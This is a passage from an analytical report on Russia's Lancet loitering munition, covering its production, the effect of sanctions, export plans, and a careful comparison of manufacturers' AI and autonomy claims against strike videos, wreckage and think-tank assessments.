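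Russia builds other attack drones in far larger numbers. Vadym Skibitskyi, deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said Russia planned to make 11,000 in August 2026 alone (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones*). His list includes the Geran, Garpiya and Gerbera families but not the Lancet. It may not have been meant to cover battlefield drones, since the same agency called the Lancet "one of the most widely used" Russian strike drones in March, according to ArmyInform.

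### Did sanctions hold output back?

The Lancet depends on foreign parts. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified many Western components from information on recovered Lancets. Luzin estimates that up to 80 percent of the components in Russian military drones were imported in 2016–2017, and he considers imported factory equipment an even bigger weakness than imported electronics. In November 2023 he expected Russia's precision-weapon capabilities to stagnate or shrink.

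For the Lancet, the rise in strikes during 2024 counts against that forecast. Romanovskiy describes how suppliers enabled ZALA to keep producing. One supplier, OMP, sold LLC CST goods worth 1.4 billion roubles in 2022–2023 and bought electric motors, aluminium products and screws from China. Other suppliers brought in Western electronics through intermediaries, including a company in Uzbekistan. An American export-control expert told IStories that this was "more difficult and costly" but possible. Sanctions probably made each Lancet more expensive to make without stopping ZALA from making more.

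A shortage of one part could still have reduced output. Published strikes fell from 126 in August 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month in September and October. Hambling linked the fall to an explosion on 9 August at an optics plant near Moscow, which he thought might have supplied the Lancet's cameras, but he concedes that nobody has proved any connection between the plant and ZALA. The monthly count was back up to 139 by January 2024.

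### From refusing exports to seeking them

In November 2023, three months after Chemezov said Rostec was meeting demand in full, Mikheyev ruled out Lancet exports because of the army's needs. But according to Kelly's report, he also said the drone did not yet have an export permit. Without one, Russia could not have exported it even with a surplus.

By August 2024 Mikheyev was advertising the Lancet for export. In Rostec's *Rosoboronexport Unveils Lancet-E System at Army 2024* (2024), he put the export potential at more than 1,000 systems, each with a reconnaissance drone and loitering munitions, but deliveries would start only "once the needs of the Russian Armed Forces are met". Chemezov was more confident about Russian arms in general. He said in Kyiv Post's *Russian Arms Exports Dip by Half, Arms Exec Admits* that exports had halved because most output went to the army, but that expanded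 capacity would soon allow Rostec to supply both the army and foreign buyers. In February 2025, according to Lenta.ru, Mikheyev said that industry could already supply both, though he too was speaking about weapons as a whole.

The export permit for the Lancet followed a year later. In April 2026 Rosoboronexport was offering an upgraded Lancet-E to Asia-Pacific buyers at a fair in Kuala Lumpur, Mandal reported for Janes in *DSA 2026*. The change from refusal to advertising is consistent with a real rise in output. But it is weak evidence of a surplus, because Russia could also have decided that foreign money was worth more than some of the Lancets its army would otherwise have fired.

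## What was promised about artificial intelligence, and what has been shown?

The Lancet can probably keep itself on a target that an operator has chosen, and newer versions seem to mark possible targets on the operator's screen. There is no good evidence that it decides for itself what to attack. Rostec came close to claiming that it does in June 2022, as did a ZALA representative in October 2026. Most statements in between were more modest, and several were about other drones.

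| Date | Speaker | Product | Claimed ability | Degree of machine control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Rostec | Lancet | Helps "independently ferret out and destroy a target" | Autonomous target selection, if taken literally |
| August 2022 | Lushnikov | Future weapons | Recognising a target from its image | Terminal guidance, perhaps with target recognition |
| January 2023 | Chemezov | Small tactical drones | Automatic detection, swarm attacks | Target recognition; unclear for swarms |
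| October 2023 | Lushnikov | Lancet | Constant upgrades to guidance | Not stated |
| May 2025 | ZALA | Two Lancet versions | "Intelligent guidance system" | Not stated |
| June 2026 | ZALA | Lancet | Marks targets, locks on after the operator confirms, finishes if the link breaks | Target recognition and terminal guidance |
| August 2026 | Lushnikov | KUB-10ME | Homing head "with elements of AI" | Probably terminal guidance |
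| October 2026 | Vadim Shevchuk, ZALA | ZALA drones in general | Classifies targets, strikes autonomously if the operator sets that task | Possibly autonomous target selection |
| November 2026 | ZALA | Arsenal, an add-on for its drones | Searches, classifies and tracks | Target recognition |

### Rostec and Lushnikov disagree

In June 2022, Rostec told TASS that the Lancet was accurate and "highly autonomous", with an optical-electronic system that "helps independently ferret out and destroy a target". Taken literally, this means the drone selects its own targets, but "helps" leaves room for an operator, and "independently" may just mean that the Lancet can search with its own camera instead of flying to coordinates. Rostec didn't say which it meant.

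Lushnikov's interview with Kommersant two months later makes the literal reading hard to believe. According to TASS's summary, carried in Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov Group plans to further develop loitering munitions*, he said that manufacturers around the world were developing software that lets a munition recognise a target from its image, with no further help from an operator. Such a weapon could also hit a moving target. "This is where we are moving toward", he said, and declined to give details. He also said that the Lancet and the KUB were not meant for moving targets, and that this was "a feature" rather than a flaw.

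To find and destroy vehicles on its own, a drone has to recognise them in its camera picture, and Lushnikov described that ability as unfinished. He is more credible on this than Rostec, which was briefly summarising the virtues of two drones. He was promoting his company's weapons, so he had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. His remark about moving targets needs some care, though, because an operator with a good video link can chase a truck by hand, whatever the designers intended.

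### Did Chemezov promise AI in the Lancet?

Chemezov's January 2023 interview appeared under the Sputnik headline *Russia Developing Swarm Attack Drones for Battlefield, Rostec CEO Reveals* (2023). After praising the Lancet, he said that "small tactical drones are also being developed". He said these drones could carry out reconnaissance, detect the enemy automatically, direct artillery, drop grenades and "launch swarm attacks".

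Chemezov's word "also" separates these drones from the Lancet, which in any case destroys itself in the strike and doesn't drop grenades. He didn't say that Rostec was developing them. His one sentence on the subject fits both meanings of "swarm". Ten pilots who send ten drones at one trench have launched a swarm in the everyday sense, but in the technical sense the drones have to coordinate with each other through software.

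The interview therefore contains no promise of AI in the Lancet. No direct promise from Chemezov has turned up elsewhere, although he speaks often and a remark in the Russian trade press could have been missed. Anyone who attributes one to him has probably combined the headline with his praise of the Lancet in the same answer.

### Lushnikov stays vague while the software arrives

Lushnikov said little more in 2023. In May he declined to describe a new munition, and in October he said in TASS's *Kalashnikov defense firm keeps upgrading Lancet combat drones* (2023) that navigation, guidance and communications needed constant development because the enemy quickly found a counter to each solution. He did not mention artificial intelligence. A promise to keep improving guidance is almost impossible to break, so it is a poor test of his reliability.

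According to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), Russian forces began using Lancets with machine vision in mid to late 2023. ISW uses the term for software that stores the image of a target and stays locked on it even if the target moves. This is terminal guidance, and it is close to what Lushnikov had described as work in progress a year earlier.

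The Lancet's lock-on mode didn't work reliably at first. ISW reports glitches in late 2023 and early 2024. In one video from late January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other videos showed successful strikes on guns and rocket launchers, but none showed the drone attacking a camouflaged target. In February 2024 Western experts questioned how automated the Lancet was and whether it could reliably recognise objects.

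Zysk, in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a 2023 study of Russian military AI, saw "a high degree of uncertainty" about whether Russia could adopt the technology widely in the short and medium term. She pointed to corruption, bureaucracy, emigration and shrinking budgets. The government's 2019 plan for AI called for 56.8 billion roubles over about four years, while the December 2022 version provided 24.6 billion over seven. She also noted that the American chip maker Nvidia had stopped selling in Russia. But Zysk warned against dismissing Russia's ambitions, and her argument was about the whole country. A single company can put useful software into one drone even if the national programme goes badly.

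### New generations with old numbers

ZALA identifies versions of the Lancet by product number, "Izdeliye" in Russian. In July 2023 it announced the Izdeliye 53, which is launched from a tube. Tubes make it easier to launch several drones in quick succession, but the drones are a swarm in the technical sense only if they coordinate after launch. The launcher also does not determine who picks the targets.

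The "new generation" that ZALA presented in May 2025 consisted of the Izdeliye 51 and 52. www1.ru's *New Generation of Lancet Loitering Munitions Developed in Russia* reports that they differed from their predecessors in "intellectual abilities", with a new "intelligent guidance system" and new communication channels. Both designations were already in use in 2022. ZALA had modernised two existing types, although the headline suggests two new drones.

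"Intellectual" is a more modest term in Russian than it sounds in English. Zysk explains that Russian writers on military technology distinguish "automation" (remote control and fixed routines) from "intellectualisation" (the addition of machine learning). So ZALA was probably claiming that the drones contained trained software of some kind. It did not say whether this software kept the drone on a target, labelled objects or chose among them.

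ZALA was more specific in July 2025, when it demonstrated both types to Russia's National Guard. According to Stepanenko and colleagues, it claimed that the new channels and "autonomous navigation" made them more resistant to jamming. Autonomous navigation means that the drone works out its position without satellites. A drone can fly a route by itself and still wait for a person to choose the target, so this claim belongs to none of the three degrees of control. It is probably the easiest claim to mistake for one about autonomous attack, because both use the word "autonomous".

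According to the same ISW update, a Ukrainian command near Kharkiv reported on 17 July that it had shot down two munitions that resembled Lancets and could select targets autonomously. The command linked this ability to the V2U, a different Russian drone. This report is also easy to misread, because a summary that omits "resembled" would present it as Ukrainian confirmation of an autonomous Lancet.

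### What ZALA claims for IRRA

The most informative claims came in 2026 from ZALA, rather than Rostec or Kalashnikov, and concern software called IRRA. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, traced the software in its April 2026 paper *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. A Lancet operator had told an interviewer that he could switch on a feature he called "Ira" in the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". CSIS found almost the same name in ZALA's descriptions of its civilian drones, where IRRA marks fires, floods and faults in energy equipment on live video. CSIS inferred that the military and civilian drones shared the software.

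ZALA confirmed the link two months later at a naval show. Lenta.ru quotes the company as saying that the system marks potential targets, then "after the operator's confirmation" locks onto the object and follows it. If the munition loses contact with the operator, it can still finish the attack. The company is describing target recognition and terminal guidance, with an operator approving the target in between.

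The state broadcaster's version by Балакирев leaves out the operator's confirmation, so its readers could reasonably conclude that nobody has to approve the target.

Vadim Shevchuk, a ZALA representative, went further at a military exercise in October. In Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой* (2026), he said ZALA trained its AI every day on material from the front. He said a drone could use its camera to tell armour from light wheeled vehicles by itself and, "if there is such a task from the operator", strike autonomously.

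This is the strongest claim that anyone at ZALA or the two larger companies has made since 2022, but its meaning depends on the word "task". Shevchuk was describing terminal guidance if the operator's task is "hit that vehicle", but autonomous target selection if it is "hit any armoured vehicle on this road", because the drone then chooses the target. He was also talking about ZALA's technology in general, in an article that covers several of its drones, and did not expressly attribute the ability to the Lancet. The article is also careless, crediting the Lancet with destroying more than 5,000 heavy vehicles and guns by the end of 2025, although LostArmour had counted only a little over 4,000 strikes of any kind by that November.

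If he did mean that the drone chooses, the claim is also hard to reconcile with Russia's diplomacy. According to Zysk, Russia's official position is that losing meaningful human control over such weapons is inadmissible, although it has opposed any binding treaty on them. Officials therefore have some reason to mention an operator, while a company at an exhibition has an incentive to leave the operator out.

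In November ZALA announced Arsenal, an onboard computer with software that fits all its drones. According to Lenta.ru, the company claims that Arsenal can search for, classify and track objects on its own, and show the speed, size, direction and distance of moving ones on a screen. ZALA's list of autonomous functions stops at tracking, and the screen suggests that a person is still watching, although "search" sounds like a step towards autonomy. Lenta.ru says in its headline that the drones hit targets without satellite navigation, but this too concerns how they find their way. Lancets at the front may not carry Arsenal yet, even if it fits them.

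### What a strike video can show

ZALA's claims have some support from combat footage. On 9 June 2026 the defence ministry released a video from the Kharkiv region. *«Ланцет» уничтожил вражеский броневик при помощи ИИ в Харьковской области* (2026), a report by the ministry's television channel, Zvezda, says that an operator on a "free hunt" spotted a Ukrainian armoured vehicle, followed it and then used an AI system to lock on, and that the Lancet destroyed it. The report gives the vehicle's speed as over 130 km/h, which is hard to believe. But if the account is broadly right, the Lancet can now do what Lushnikov said in 2022 it wasn't meant for. The strike is also a clear case of terminal guidance, since the operator found the vehicle and decided to attack it.

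Videos like this can show that a Lancet hit a moving vehicle and that a marker stayed on the vehicle during the approach, but not who put the marker there. The picture would look much the same whether an operator clicked on the vehicle or approved a suggestion by the software.

The videos are even weaker evidence for ZALA's main claim, that the Lancet finishes its attack after its link to the operator breaks. If the drone's camera picture reached the operator until impact, the link was working. To demonstrate the claim, ZALA would need to show the picture freezing, along with a second drone's footage of the hit. Even then, viewers would have to trust that the two recordings showed the same attack.

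Viewers can also read too much into the on-screen symbols. In August 2026 a pro-war Telegram channel studied footage of a Lancet strike and wrote that "one may suppose" the drone gathers several characteristics of a target before classifying it as suitable. The channel based this on the detection range and "indirect signs". But Lenta.ru opened its report by stating as fact that Lancets can automatically collect a target's characteristics.

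Sceptics also have to rely on interpreting videos. ZALA had credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked like that of a human-controlled drone. They may be right, though either good guidance software or a skilled pilot could produce a similar path. The January 2024 miss is more informative because the video shows the lock failing. However, one miss is not enough to calculate a failure rate, and software from early 2024 is a poor guide to what ZALA was using in 2026.

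### What the wreckage adds

Wreckage provides evidence that is harder to stage. ArmyInform reports that in March 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence identified the remains of a drone shot down over Kyiv on 16 March as a Lancet. The agency also found that, despite Nvidia's withdrawal from Russia, Russia was using AI modules based on the company's Jetson, a small computer for robots, in its attempts at autonomous targeting.

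Euromaidan Press, an independent Ukrainian outlet, reported in *GUR*, its account of the findings, that pilots still steer the Lancet and that fully autonomous weapons were "still out of reach", although automatic tracking and visual lock-on were already in use. Developers told the outlet that Nvidia boards were useful for these functions but expensive for a drone that flies once. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in tighter sanctions, so it has reason to emphasise the American parts. It has less reason to play down the Lancet's autonomy, since a more frightening weapon would strengthen its case.

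The board alone doesn't show who chooses the Lancet's targets, because the same computer can run software for any of the three degrees of control. CSIS reaches a very different conclusion about the V2U, which also has a Jetson.

CSIS judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system", the V2U. Its best evidence is that V2Us the Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communication, so nobody could have approved their targets in flight. Those recovered that summer had modems. CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. It suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, but acknowledges that this is more speculative.

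CSIS describes the reverse arrangement for the Lancet, in which people at a ground station choose the target from the reconnaissance drone's video and send the Lancet the target's coordinates and a picture. CSIS sees a move towards giving software a decisive role once an attack has begun, but it treats the Lancet mainly as the weapon that carries out the operators' decision. CSIS made this assessment before ZALA's statement in June and Shevchuk's in October. ZALA's statement fits it well, and Shevchuk's would challenge it only on the stronger reading.

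Later reports of autonomous attacks don't change this assessment of the Lancet. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, describes a drone that had no connection to its operator, chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. In September Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Russia had overtaken Ukraine in this field. According to RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), the autonomous drones he named were the V2U and a new version of the Molniya.

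The ordinary Molniya is further evidence that the Lancet's proven abilities are no longer exceptional. CSIS reports that all mass-produced Molniyas have basic software that keeps them on a target after the operator has locked on, even if the signal fails. It estimates that a well-equipped Molniya costs about $5,000, a tenth of its estimate for a Lancet. ZALA may still offer better target recognition, since the Molniya's software follows a moving shape but cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

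### Lushnikov's new candidate, the KUB-10ME

Lushnikov finally made a direct claim about AI on 9 August 2026, but it was about the KUB-10ME rather than the Lancet. Говорит Москва's *В зоне СВО появится новый боеприпас «Куб-10МЭ» с искусственным интеллектом* quotes him telling TASS, "We reworked the airframe". He said the drone had an 11 kg warhead and a homing head with "elements of AI", and that it had "already gone to the army" and would soon be at the front. Российская газета's *"Калашников" анонсировал скорое появление в зоне СВО боеприпаса "Куб-10МЭ" с ИИ* (2026) reports that the KUB-10ME works with a reconnaissance drone, the Skat 350M, which also relays its signal.

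A homing head steers a weapon towards a target, so "elements of AI" most naturally refers to terminal guidance. That phrase is more cautious than Российская газета's headline, which simply has "with AI". In a second article that day, *"Умный охотник"* (2026), the newspaper, not Lushnikov, called the drone a "smart hunter" and suggested that it could become the flagship of Russia's AI drones.

Yuri Knutov, a Russian historian of air defence, told Говорит Москва the same day that the operator still decides whether the KUB-10ME strikes (*Военный эксперт не увидел рисков при внедрении элементов ИИ в боеприпасы*). He doesn't speak for Kalashnikov, and he put the warhead at 10 kg rather than 11, so he may not have had inside information. But his account fits a drone that works with a relay, since a weapon that chose its own targets would have less need of one. Lushnikov told Kommersant in August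 2022 that Kalashnikov was working on roughly this technology. If the homing head works as advertised, the company will have delivered it four years later, in the KUB rather than the Lancet. The KUB-10ME had yet to reach the front when Knutov spoke, so there was no combat record to show whether the homing head worked.
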